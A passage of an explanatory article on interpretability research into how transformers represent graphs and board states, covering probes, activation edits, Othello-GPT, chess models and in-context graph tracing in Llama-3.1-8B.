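# How transformers represent graphs, adjacency structure and in-context world models

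## Graphs, activations and the tools for reading and editing them

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts how it continues. Almost every large language model is one. The sequence often describes something that has its own structure. For example, the moves of a board game imply a position, and a list of places visited in order implies a network of roads. Training a model to predict the next item does not require it to learn this structure, but researchers have found traces of it in the numbers that transformers compute when making predictions. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Reading these traces could show how a model represents its situation before it acts if the model relies on them, but could mislead if they are a side effect of some other process.

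### Inside a transformer

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that recurs in this research). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, while a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

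h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

The residual stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vectors plus everything the layers so far have added. The vectors the model computes at each position and layer are its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). At each position, a head computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the residual stream. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one earlier position effectively copies information from that position.

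Two kinds of attention head matter a great deal for walks and lists of moves. In the sequence A B C D A, a previous-token head copies information about the first A into the residual stream at B, which marks that position as "preceded by A". At the second A, an induction head attends to the marked position and copies B forward, raising the probability of B as the next token. Together the two heads form an induction circuit, which is central to the account of how models learn from a prompt in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The circuit needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. It works for any A and B, even if they never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues also argued, on less direct evidence, that in large models the same heads complete looser patterns, in which the earlier pair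 only resembles the present one.

Researchers find induction heads in a large model by giving it the same random string of tokens twice in a row. The blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* uses strings of 32 tokens. It ranks the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how much attention each head places, during the second copy, on the token that followed the current token in the first copy. Because the strings are random, familiar phrases cannot account for a high score.

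### Graphs in the weights and graphs in the prompt

A graph is a set of items, the nodes, together with links between pairs of them, the edges. Four nodes A, B, C and D make a ring if A links to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. An adjacency matrix records this as a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
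| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table lists individual edges, which together determine facts about the whole ring. For example, A and C share no edge, but two paths of length 2 connect them, one through B and one through D. Squaring the matrix gives this count as the entry in row A, column C. A model could represent the individual edges without having computed path counts or other facts about the whole ring.

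A random walk turns a graph into a sequence. It starts at some node and moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour, so on the ring a walk at A goes to B or D with equal probability. One walk might run A B C B A D. Every consecutive pair is an edge, and a long enough walk will almost certainly include every edge in the graph. In *ICLR* (here short for in-context learning of representations), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave language models prompts made of such walks, with ordinary words like "apple" and "bird" as node names. The model then had to predict a valid next node, meaning any neighbour of the current one, a task called graph tracing. For rings, Park and colleagues replaced the walk with randomly sampled pairs of neighbours.

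In graph tracing, the graph is new to the model. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that define its computations, and a graph whose edges occur repeatedly in the training data can be stored in them. When a new graph is given in the prompt, the weights don't change, and whatever the model works out about the graph exists only in its activations. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that everything learned this way is lost between calls to the model unless someone puts it into the next prompt.

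Whether a graph is stored in a model's weights or listed in its prompt can decide whether the model succeeds. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) studies path-star graphs, in which separate paths of equal length branch out from one root node. The task is to give the path from the root to a named end point. In earlier work, each prompt listed a new graph, and models trained to predict the next token failed even on small graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead trained a transformer on the edges of one fixed graph and on full paths to some of its end points. The transformer then found paths to the remaining end points without a list of edges in the prompt, even when the graph was very large. Results about graphs in the weights therefore may not hold for graphs in the prompt, or vice versa.

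### Reading activations with probes

A researcher who suspects that activations carry some fact, say whether B and C share an edge, can test this with a probe. The researcher records activations on many prompts, labels each with the true answer, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum,

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the activation vector, W and b are numbers set in training, and g turns the sum into a prediction. For a yes-or-no fact, this amounts to measuring how far h lies along one direction. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with hidden layers of its own. It can detect combinations that no weighted sum can, for instance a property that holds when exactly one of two features is present.

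However, a probe that flexible may compute the answer itself from related information. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which a sufficiently complex mapping matched even randomly initialised networks to any structure the experimenter chose. Hewitt and Liang introduced one safeguard, the control task, in 2019. They assigned random labels to the inputs, trained the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. If a probe scored 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its high accuracy would mainly reflect its own capacity.

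A linear probe that passes this check still supports only a fairly modest conclusion. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that researchers have variously interpreted good probe performance as a sign of a representation's quality or of how easily information can be extracted from it. Neither interpretation establishes that the model uses the information. The probe may have picked up a correlated feature, or the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. With thousands of dimensions available, some weighted sum could easily match a simple fact by chance. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

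### Editing activations

Researchers test whether a model uses what a probe reads by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. This is called an intervention. In a simplified example, the activations have only two numbers, and the probe reads the first, where a positive value means that B and C share an edge. A prompt in which B and C share an edge produces (3, 4), and one in which they don't produces (−3, 1).

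In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt while inserting activations saved from the other. Replacing the whole vector gives (−3, 1) and carries over everything that differs between the prompts. Replacing only the part that the probe reads gives (−3, 4). If the model then predicts as though B and C were unlinked, it uses the information in the replaced part.

To add a direction to an activation h, a researcher picks a vector v and a strength α and computes h + αv, which needs no second run. With v = (1, 0) and α = −6, the vector (3, 4) again becomes (−3, 4). The vector v can be either the weights of a linear probe or the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts.

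Erasing a direction removes the information instead of changing it. For a probe with weight vector w, the edited activation is

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which turns both (3, 4) and (−3, 4) into (0, 4), so that this probe can no longer tell them apart. Often the information lies along several directions, a subspace. Researchers then repeat the procedure, fitting a new probe after each removal and erasing what it finds. A coarser method, ablation, sets the entire output of an attention head to zero, and so tests the contribution of a component of the model instead of a direction in its activations.

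These tests can mislead too. If predictions survive an erasure, the model may hold another copy of the information or reach its answer by a different route. If predictions get worse, the erased directions may have carried something else the model needed. Barez and colleagues warn that an added direction can produce the expected output through pathways that have little to do with the normal computation. An intervention is therefore most convincing when replacing one graph with another in the activations changes the predictions to the moves the new graph allows, and an equally large edit in a random direction does not.

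### Measuring the layout of a graph

Probes usually target one fact at a time. To see whether a whole graph has left its mark, researchers can compare the positions of its nodes in activation space. Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over the most recent 50 tokens, which gave one vector per node, and then computed the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²,

where xᵢ is the vector for node i and Aᵢⱼ is the entry for nodes i and j in the adjacency matrix. Since that entry is 0 for unlinked pairs, the sum includes only squared distances between neighbours. A low value means that linked nodes lie close together.

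The ring makes a convenient test. Put A, B, C and D on the corners of a unit square, in that order, and then let B and C trade places. Counting each pair once, the squared distances are:

| Pair | Linked? | Right order | B and C swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | yes | 1 | 2 |
| B–C | yes | 1 | 1 |
| C–D | yes | 1 | 2 |
| D–A | yes | 1 | 1 |
| A–C | no | 2 | 1 |
| B–D | no | 2 | 1 |
| Total, linked pairs | | 4 | 6 |
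| Total, all pairs | | 8 | 8 |

The energy rises from 4 to 6, as it should, because the swap puts two pairs of neighbours on opposite corners. But raw energy also depends on scale. Shrinking the correctly ordered square to half its width lowers the energy from 4 to 1, although the arrangement is no better than before. If all four nodes collapse to a single point, the energy reaches zero, its lowest possible value, even though the ring is gone.

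*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs, which removes the effect of scale. The ring then scores 4/8 in the right order and 6/8 after the swap, whatever the size of the square. If all the points collapse into one, the ratio is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined. Each ratio needs to be compared with a baseline for its graph. For the ring, placing the four names on the corners at random gives 4/6 on average, the share of pairs that have an edge, and no arrangement of the four points, square or not, scores below 4/8. On a four-by-four grid, only 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbours, so the random average is 0.2, a ratio the ring cannot reach.

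Because the numerator covers only neighbours, Lepori and colleagues add another measure, the correlation between distances in activation space and distances in the graph. With graph distance counted in steps around the ring, the correlation is 1 for the right order and −0.5 after the swap. Both measures describe where the vectors lie but, like a probe, don't show whether the model uses that arrangement.

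### World models and three rival accounts

Claims that a network has a "world model" are often hard to assess because the term is unclear. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that experiments can test. A world, such as a game in progress, produces data, such as a list of moves. A network turns the data into activations and the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function, typically a linear probe, maps them onto a correct, simplified description of the world. For a board game, the position read from the activations must match the position on the board, at least approximately. Perfect predictions are not enough, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions without error from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying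 that such a program has a model of the game. The definition does not require the network to be able to simulate what an action would lead to.

This definition alone admits trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read the same description straight from the input; otherwise the network need not have computed it. It is *emergent* only if the description cannot be read just as simply from the output. This excludes cases such as a network trained to report a review's sentiment, which will naturally represent sentiment. A world model is *causal* if its state determines some aspect of the network's output, which interventions can test. A *local* world model holds only in some situations, and they suspect that no one will find more than this in a general-purpose system.

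A world model in the full sense is an internal representation of the situation that can be read from activations and that affects the model's predictions. The second, causal condition is the more important one. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if it can be decoded there but does not affect the response. They call it flexibly deployable if it also affects responses in contexts other than the one that produced it, such as a new task about the same graph.

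There are three competing accounts of the evidence. The first is that the model builds a map of its situation and uses it. Park and colleagues argue that in graph tracing, the reorganisation of the activations allows the model to perform the task. The second is that the apparent map is a by-product of copying and local rules. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that, in the same task, induction circuits retrieve which word followed which, while previous-token heads produce the map-like layout by mixing each word's vector with a neighbour's. The third is that the activations do encode the structure, but models seldom use it. Lepori and colleagues defend this account with tasks in which a model must apply a graph after the walk has ended.

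## The view that models work out the state of a game and use it

The evidence for the first view, that a model builds a map of its situation and uses it, comes mainly from board games. A list of moves doesn't include the position on the board, but the position determines which moves are legal, and a short program can compute it to compare with what the model represents. In experiments on Othello since 2022, researchers have read positions from a transformer's activations, edited the activations to represent different positions, and found that the model then predicts the moves that are legal in the new positions.

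### A model trained on lists of moves

Two Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so a list of moves shows who first filled a square but not who holds it now.

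In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists, all from games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 squares that start empty had its own token, such as C5. The data contained no explicit statement that C4 lies next to C5, that two players take turns, or that discs flip. The model was trained only to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

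Othello has far too many possible games for a model to memorise them all, but the team still tested for memorisation. They removed every game that begins with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained a new model on 20 million of the rest. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, each to classify one square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% on an untrained copy of the network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error of only 1.7% at the seventh layer of the trained network, compared with 26.2% on the untrained one. The untrained network is the right comparison because even random weights pass on some information about which moves occurred.

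*Agentic Large Language Models* cautions that the nonlinear probe in this result may be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the activations. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, so training must have added something that makes the board easier to extract. But the activations still might not contain a fully computed board, and the model might never use what training added. To find out, the team edited the activations.

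### From one changed disc to a new set of moves

Suppose it is black's turn and three neighbouring squares in a line hold, in order, a black disc, a white disc and nothing. Black may play on the empty square because the move traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped white discs along another line. Other moves might become legal, since the extra black disc could be the far end of a trap elsewhere. Changing one disc therefore gives a definite new list of legal moves to compare with the model's predictions.

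The prompt stays the same throughout the edit. The model processes the moves as usual up to layer 4, where the researchers take the activation x at the last token and choose a target board B′ that differs from the real one in a single disc. They compute how far the probe's reading is from B′, a quantity L, and how L would change with each number in x. Then they shift x in the direction that lowers L:

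x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α sets the size of the step. After several steps the probe reads the disc as black. The next layer now runs on the edited activation, but it partly undoes the change, because attention also brings in information from earlier tokens that nobody has edited. So the researchers repeat the edit after each remaining layer, and only then let the model convert the final vector into probabilities for the next move.

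If the edited board has N legal moves, the researchers take the model's N most probable moves and count the illegal ones it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 test cases, the model's original predictions had an average of 2.68 errors when scored against the edited boards. The edits lowered this to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases the target board was one that no sequence of legal moves can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second set is the harder test for anyone who suspects memorisation, because no training game could have contained such a position. (Whether activations also reveal that a move in the prompt broke the rules, the subject of *From States to Dynamics* (2026), is a separate question.)

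### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe can recover the board from Othello-GPT if the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. With these labels a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75.0% with the old ones. Earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels, though their failure had suggested that the model stored the board in some complicated form.

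The two codings contain the same information once the turn is known, but converting one into the other takes a step that no weighted sum can perform:

| Player to move | Disc on the square | Relative label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | mine |
| Black | White | yours |
| White | Black | yours |
| White | White | mine |

A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Neither the relative label nor the turn alone gives any information about the colour, and adding them together with any weights doesn't help. A nonlinear probe can combine them to recover the colour, which explains why it succeeded in 2022. The relative coding also suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Some of the model's attention heads follow the same division, attending only to the current player's moves or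 only to the opponent's.

Linear directions allow a much simpler edit. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the older method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors per case.

They also found a direction for each square that indicates whether the latest move flipped its disc. Subtracting that direction for a disc that had just flipped cut errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the predictions depend partly on this signal. The signal is a clue to how the model works out the board. A program would normally update the position after each move, but an eight-layer transformer cannot do 60 updates in a row.

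A linear probe could have found one copy of the board while the model used another. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) checked for a second copy. Its linear probe at layer 5 was 99.4% accurate. After the directions this probe used were erased, a new probe trained on what remained was 33% accurate, which is chance for three labels. So layer 5 has no second copy that a linear probe can read, though it could still have a nonlinear one.

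This account fits the late game less well. If the model first works out the board and then the legal moves, the full board should be readable at an earlier layer than the moves. From about move 30 on, Nanda and colleagues often found that the moves were readable first, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be readable, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible. Edits still worked after move 30, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without an edit, so the model was still using the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler ways of finding legal moves when few squares are empty. Others go much further and think that local rules explain most of the model's behaviour.

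Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, asked whether the result depends on one small network. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers then used linear maps to align the models' activations with one another. Cosine similarity after alignment, where 1 means that vectors point the same way, ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than probing. The results show that different architectures learn similar representations, but models trained on the same moves could share features of the moves as well as of the board. The study also did not edit the models' activations, so the earlier interventions remain better evidence that a model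 uses what it encodes.

### Chess games between people

The Othello edits worked on a model trained on random games. Nanda and colleagues' methods gave poor results on a model trained on games between people, which raised the possibility that models learn a usable representation of the board only from artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the roughly 130,000 human games were too few. He therefore turned to chess and trained models of 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models read each game one character at a time.

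A chess probe labels each square as empty or as one of six pieces in either colour, which gives 13 options. Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger model, against about 75% in an untrained one. To test whether the model used this board, Karvonen picked a piece the model was about to move, subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the model's activations, and sampled new moves. Without the edit, about 41% of the sampled moves were legal on a board without the piece, and the illegal ones usually moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal in the larger model. The edit was less clean than those in Othello. After Karvonen deleted one pawn, the probe readings for other pawns also became less distinct.

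Models trained on human games also encode how skilled the players are. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, compared with about 70% on untrained networks. When Karvonen added a "high skill" direction to the larger model in games that began with 20 random moves, its win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. So the model's predictions depend on an estimate of the players' skill as well as on the position. These results don't show that the model considers future moves, which researchers have studied separately in other chess networks.

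### How much of the board needs no computation

An accuracy of 99% sounds decisive, but its meaning depends on how well one could do with very little. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, without the model. The ceiling is the accuracy that the full input allows. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom, and asks what share of it a probe recovers:

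share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg trained classifiers on three increasingly detailed descriptions of each square, none of which simulated flips. With only the square's location and the move number, accuracy was 0.62. Adding information about the last few moves raised it to 0.66. The third description included who had placed a disc on the square, if anyone had, and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped, and accuracy rose to about 0.80. Much of that accuracy comes from empty squares, which are easy to classify because a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there. On occupied squares alone, accuracy was about 0.65.

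Against this third floor, the two linear probes look very different:

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The black-and-white probe does worse than a record of who placed each disc, so its score is no evidence that the model computes flips. The mine-and-theirs probe recovers 92% of the accuracy that only knowledge of the flips can add. Garg also gave linear probes both the placement record and the activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy by 0.18 with mine-and-theirs labels but did not raise it with black-and-white labels. The negative score for black and white doesn't mean that the model lacks the information, because a nonlinear probe with those labels reached 0.89. The earlier table shows why a linear probe cannot.

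The floor also helps to check that a world model is learned rather than already readable from the input. Li and colleagues set this condition in 2025 and used word statistics to show how easily a study can fail it. Counts of which words occur together already give a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. Othello-GPT's relative board passes a fairly demanding version of the test, since even flexible classifiers fall far short of recovering it from the placement record.

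Garg notes that a description that approximated flips with rules of thumb would set a higher floor, since it would predict more of the board and leave the model less to add. The dispute over local rules is partly about how good such approximations can get. A floor also doesn't show whether the model uses the information, so it complements the edits but doesn't replace them.

### Squares and colours as separate parts

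The linear probes find 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Taken separately, they say nothing about what "C5 is mine" has in common with "C5 is empty" or with "D5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, designed a probe that builds all 192 from shared parts. It learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each label (the "colour", with "empty" counted as one), and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix B. The score for square s having colour c is

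rₛᵀ B f_c.

A board of two squares shows the principle. Let the square vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the colour vectors be (1, 0) for "mine" and (0, 1) for "yours". Multiplying a square vector by a colour vector gives a small table, and adding up the tables gives B. If the first square is "mine" and the second is "yours", then

B = [1 0; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first row holds the colour of the first square, and the formula gives a score of 1 for "mine" and 0 for "yours". To make the second square "mine", one replaces its part of the sum, and B becomes [1 0; 1 0].

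On Othello-GPT, a probe that used 52 numbers for each square vector and two for each colour vector matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. A standard compression of the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%, so splitting the board into squares and colours captures something that generic compression misses. Using fewer parameters matters because a probe with 64 numbers per square could give every square its own slot and just restate the original 192 directions.

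To make the edits, Lee and colleagues swapped a square's colour in B, translated the change back into an activation vector, and added it at every layer. Errors were near zero, even with several squares changed at once. Edits with ordinary linear probes did equally well, so the result is not evidence that the model uses the new format rather than a linear one. The researchers also searched for the best edit strength separately for each test case, which makes low errors easier to achieve than a single fixed strength would.

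The square vectors may be the more interesting result for the study of graphs, because a board is a graph with an edge between any two adjacent squares, and those edges never appear in the lists of moves. When Lee and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of each square vector, about 60% were adjacent on the board, and most of the rest lay on the same row, column or diagonal. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The probe's design and the statistics of real positions could produce some of this pattern by themselves. To measure how much, the researchers trained the same probe on real positions encoded with random vectors in place of the model's activations, and distance then explained 24% of the variation. With random colours on the squares, it explained 3%.

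Lee and colleagues' result concerns how the known directions relate to one another. They do not claim that Othello-GPT computes such products or stores squares and colours separately.

### One network, several sets of rules

All these models learned one game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same size on equal amounts of two games to see whether each network would keep a separate board for each game. They paired ordinary Othello with each of three variants. In the first, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In the second, trapped discs disappear, and the starting position and the rule for legal moves are also different. The third has the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

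The networks largely shared one board code between games. In the two variants with changed rules, Chawla and colleagues edited positions from one game with directions learned from the other. This worked nearly as well as using the matching directions, even for the game with disappearing discs, where the two sets of directions were only moderately alike. For the game with scrambled square names, the directions had a cosine similarity of just 0.03. After a single rotation of the activation space, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for rotated random directions. When the researchers gave the network ordinary games and rotated its activations at any layer but the last, it predicted the right moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly, so its board code depends very little on what the squares are called.

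Sharing a code between ordinary Othello and the variant with fewer flips creates a problem, because the same moves are often legal in both games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the network's solution to a few components. An MLP in layer 4 adds a signal about which game is in progress, concentrated on the squares where the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes it on. In positions that fit both games, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability assigned to moves that only one game allows. Steering the components in one direction raised this share to 68%, and steering them in the other cut it to 1%. Steering a different head in the same layer had no effect.

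The network behaved differently when the variant had disappearing discs. Random games under those rules very rarely look like ordinary Othello for more than about 12 moves, so the network gains little from tracking both boards. On longer sequences that fit both games, a probe at layer 5 read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with only 67%. Steering layer 2 towards the variant raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77%. Reading a board from this network therefore requires knowing which game's board it mainly represents, because it encodes the other only partly. The study covered one small architecture and equal mixtures of two games, so it does not show how a model would divide its capacity among hundreds of games.

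### A new position on a familiar board

Most positions that arise after the opening did not appear in Othello-GPT's training data. The model computes them from the prompt and represents them only in its activations, so to that extent the Othello evidence already concerns structure found in context. But the model learned everything it uses to construct a position during training, from 20 million games. The adjacency of squares, the rules for flipping discs, and the direction that represents "C5 is mine" are the same in every game. In graph terms, the nodes and edges are fixed in the weights, and the prompt determines only the label on each node.

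A random walk over words like "apple" and "bird" is a harder case because the edges are new to the model. MetaOthello is closer to this case than ordinary Othello, since the prompt also determines which rules apply, but the network had already trained on 20 million games under each of the two sets of rules. The names of the squares make no difference to the network, but this too came from long training with both sets of names. None of these studies tested whether a trained model could build a map of an unfamiliar board.

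The training task also encourages the model to track the board. Legal moves depend on the position and on whose turn it is, so an accurate board improves almost every prediction that Othello-GPT makes. A general language model, by contrast, reads a new graph once, amid text on many other subjects, and may be able to continue a walk by copying earlier steps. Finally, the researchers tested nearly all their edits on the next move, which is the prediction the model developed its board to make. To be flexibly deployable, in Lepori and colleagues' sense, a representation would also have to serve a different task, such as answering a question about the position, and a model that can output only moves cannot be tested this way.

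## Graphs learned from a random walk in the prompt

Othello-GPT was trained on millions of games on the same board before researchers read positions from its activations. Park and colleagues used graph tracing to look for a map that the model could not have learned in training. With a long enough prompt, the words' activations took on the shape of the graph. If the model relies on this layout to predict valid next words, the first view applies to graphs learned in context as well as boards learned in training.

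### Sixteen words on a grid

For their main experiment, Park and colleagues placed 16 words at random on a four-by-four grid and linked each word to those directly beside, above or below it. A random walk on this grid might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". They prompted Llama-3.1-8B with a long walk and did not mention the grid. They also used a hexagonal (honeycomb) lattice and a ring of ten foods, for which the prompt listed pairs of neighbours.

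At each layer, they averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens. Each of the 16 words occurs only about three times in that window, and some might not occur at all, so the team ran a batch of prompts, each starting from a different word. Ransome points out in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* that the number of occurrences per word still varies. He averaged the last four occurrences of each word instead and got steadier plots of the same grid.

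Each average is a list of 4,096 numbers, too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the 16 averages differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Park and colleagues plotted each word by its position along the first two directions, or components. Unlike a probe, PCA uses no information about the graph, so it cannot have learned the grid from labels.

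In plots of layer 26 at 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens, the words gradually form the grid, with neighbours next to each other. The arrangement also depends on the layer. In the ring of foods, "apple" and "orange" are close together at layer 6, as one would expect from their usual meanings, but by layer 26 they are on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

The layout is easy to reproduce. Park and colleagues found it in four other Llama and Gemma models. Lepori and colleagues doubt that models can use it in later tasks, but they also found it in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, although in some combinations of model and graph it formed early and then degraded. Ransome also recovered several new graph shapes, one of which seemed to need three dimensions.

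The directions that hold the layout change with the arrangement of the words. When Ransome repeated the experiment with the same words in the same places, the first two components spanned nearly the same plane each time, but the planes were barely related when he shuffled the words around the grid. A researcher therefore has to find the directions again for each new arrangement, whereas in Othello-GPT the direction for "C5 is mine" is the same in every game and needs to be found only once.

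### Which comes first, the layout or the accuracy?

Park and colleagues defined rule-following accuracy as the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. Suppose the graph is a line, apple–car–bird–water, and the walk has reached "car". If the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.5 and "bird" 0.3, its accuracy is 0.8. On the four-by-four grid, a word has three neighbours on average, so guessing at random among the 16 words scores about 19%. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reproduced the experiment and found that Llama-3.1-8B reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 tokens.

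Park and colleagues then plotted accuracy and Dirichlet energy against prompt length. In every model and graph they tried, energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. They conclude that the model learns the structure first and that the reorganised activations then allow it to make valid predictions. Energy never reached zero, so the words had not all collapsed to one point. The curves also looked similar, though noisier, after the team standardised the activations to rule out such a collapse.

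The order of events fits this reading but is weak evidence for it. Each extra step of the walk gives the model more edges to copy and more neighbours to average over, so the layout and the accuracy could both improve without either causing the other. Also, the energy, or total distance between neighbours, is low before accuracy starts to climb steeply, but the layout need not look much like a grid at that point. On the 16-word grid, Park and colleagues place the start of the climb at about 26 words, while the grid in their plots takes shape over hundreds.

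### Could the model just be copying?

A model could do well at graph tracing with no map at all. If "car" came up earlier in the walk, the word that followed it then must be a neighbour, so repeating that word is always a valid answer. Park and colleagues call this the memorisation solution. They give it a score of 1 if the current word has already appeared and 0 if it has not. If each of the n words is equally likely at every step, the expected score after l words is

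p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

A stricter version requires two earlier appearances, which means subtracting the chance of exactly one:

p₂ = p₁ − l(1/n)((n − 1)/n)ˡ⁻¹.

For a grid of 25 words, the formulas give:

| Words so far | Seen at least once | Seen at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Park and colleagues compared these curves with Llama's accuracy on a 25-word grid and a 50-word ring, and neither matched. Accuracy rose very slowly at first, then much faster after a fairly sharp bend. They add that copying would not explain why the activations reorganise.

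This comparison is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the researchers plotted accuracy against the logarithm of context length, and on that scale the copying curve also starts slowly and then steepens. In the 25-word example, doubling the context from one word to two adds 0.04 to the score, while doubling it from 25 to 50 adds 0.23. So a slow phase followed by a fast one doesn't count against copying, and the argument has to rest on the exact shape and timing of the curves.

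The formula gets the timing wrong for a walk because a walk often doubles back. On the four-by-four grid, the current word matches the word two steps earlier a third of the time, but the formula gives only a 12% chance that it appeared among the previous two words. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, avoided the problem by counting how often the current word had actually occurred earlier with a successor. They tested models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters on the grid task, and treated the resulting curves as a guide to when copying becomes possible, not as a limit on what a model can learn.

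On hexagonal lattices, Llama's accuracy was generally below both of the original copying curves. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama might use a different process there, but a model that copied unreliably would also fall below the curves. Their baseline excludes a perfect copier that needs one or two exposures, but not the attention heads that the copying explanation relies on, which may need more exposures and may sometimes fail.

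### Why a grid appears at all

Park and colleagues propose that the model implicitly minimises Dirichlet energy as it reads. To see what this would produce, give each node a single number and look for the assignment with the lowest energy. Giving every node the same number yields zero energy but says nothing about the graph. If each new assignment must be at right angles to the previous ones and have a fixed length, the next two describe the graph's layout. For the ring A, B, C, D they can be, up to scale,

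(1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1).

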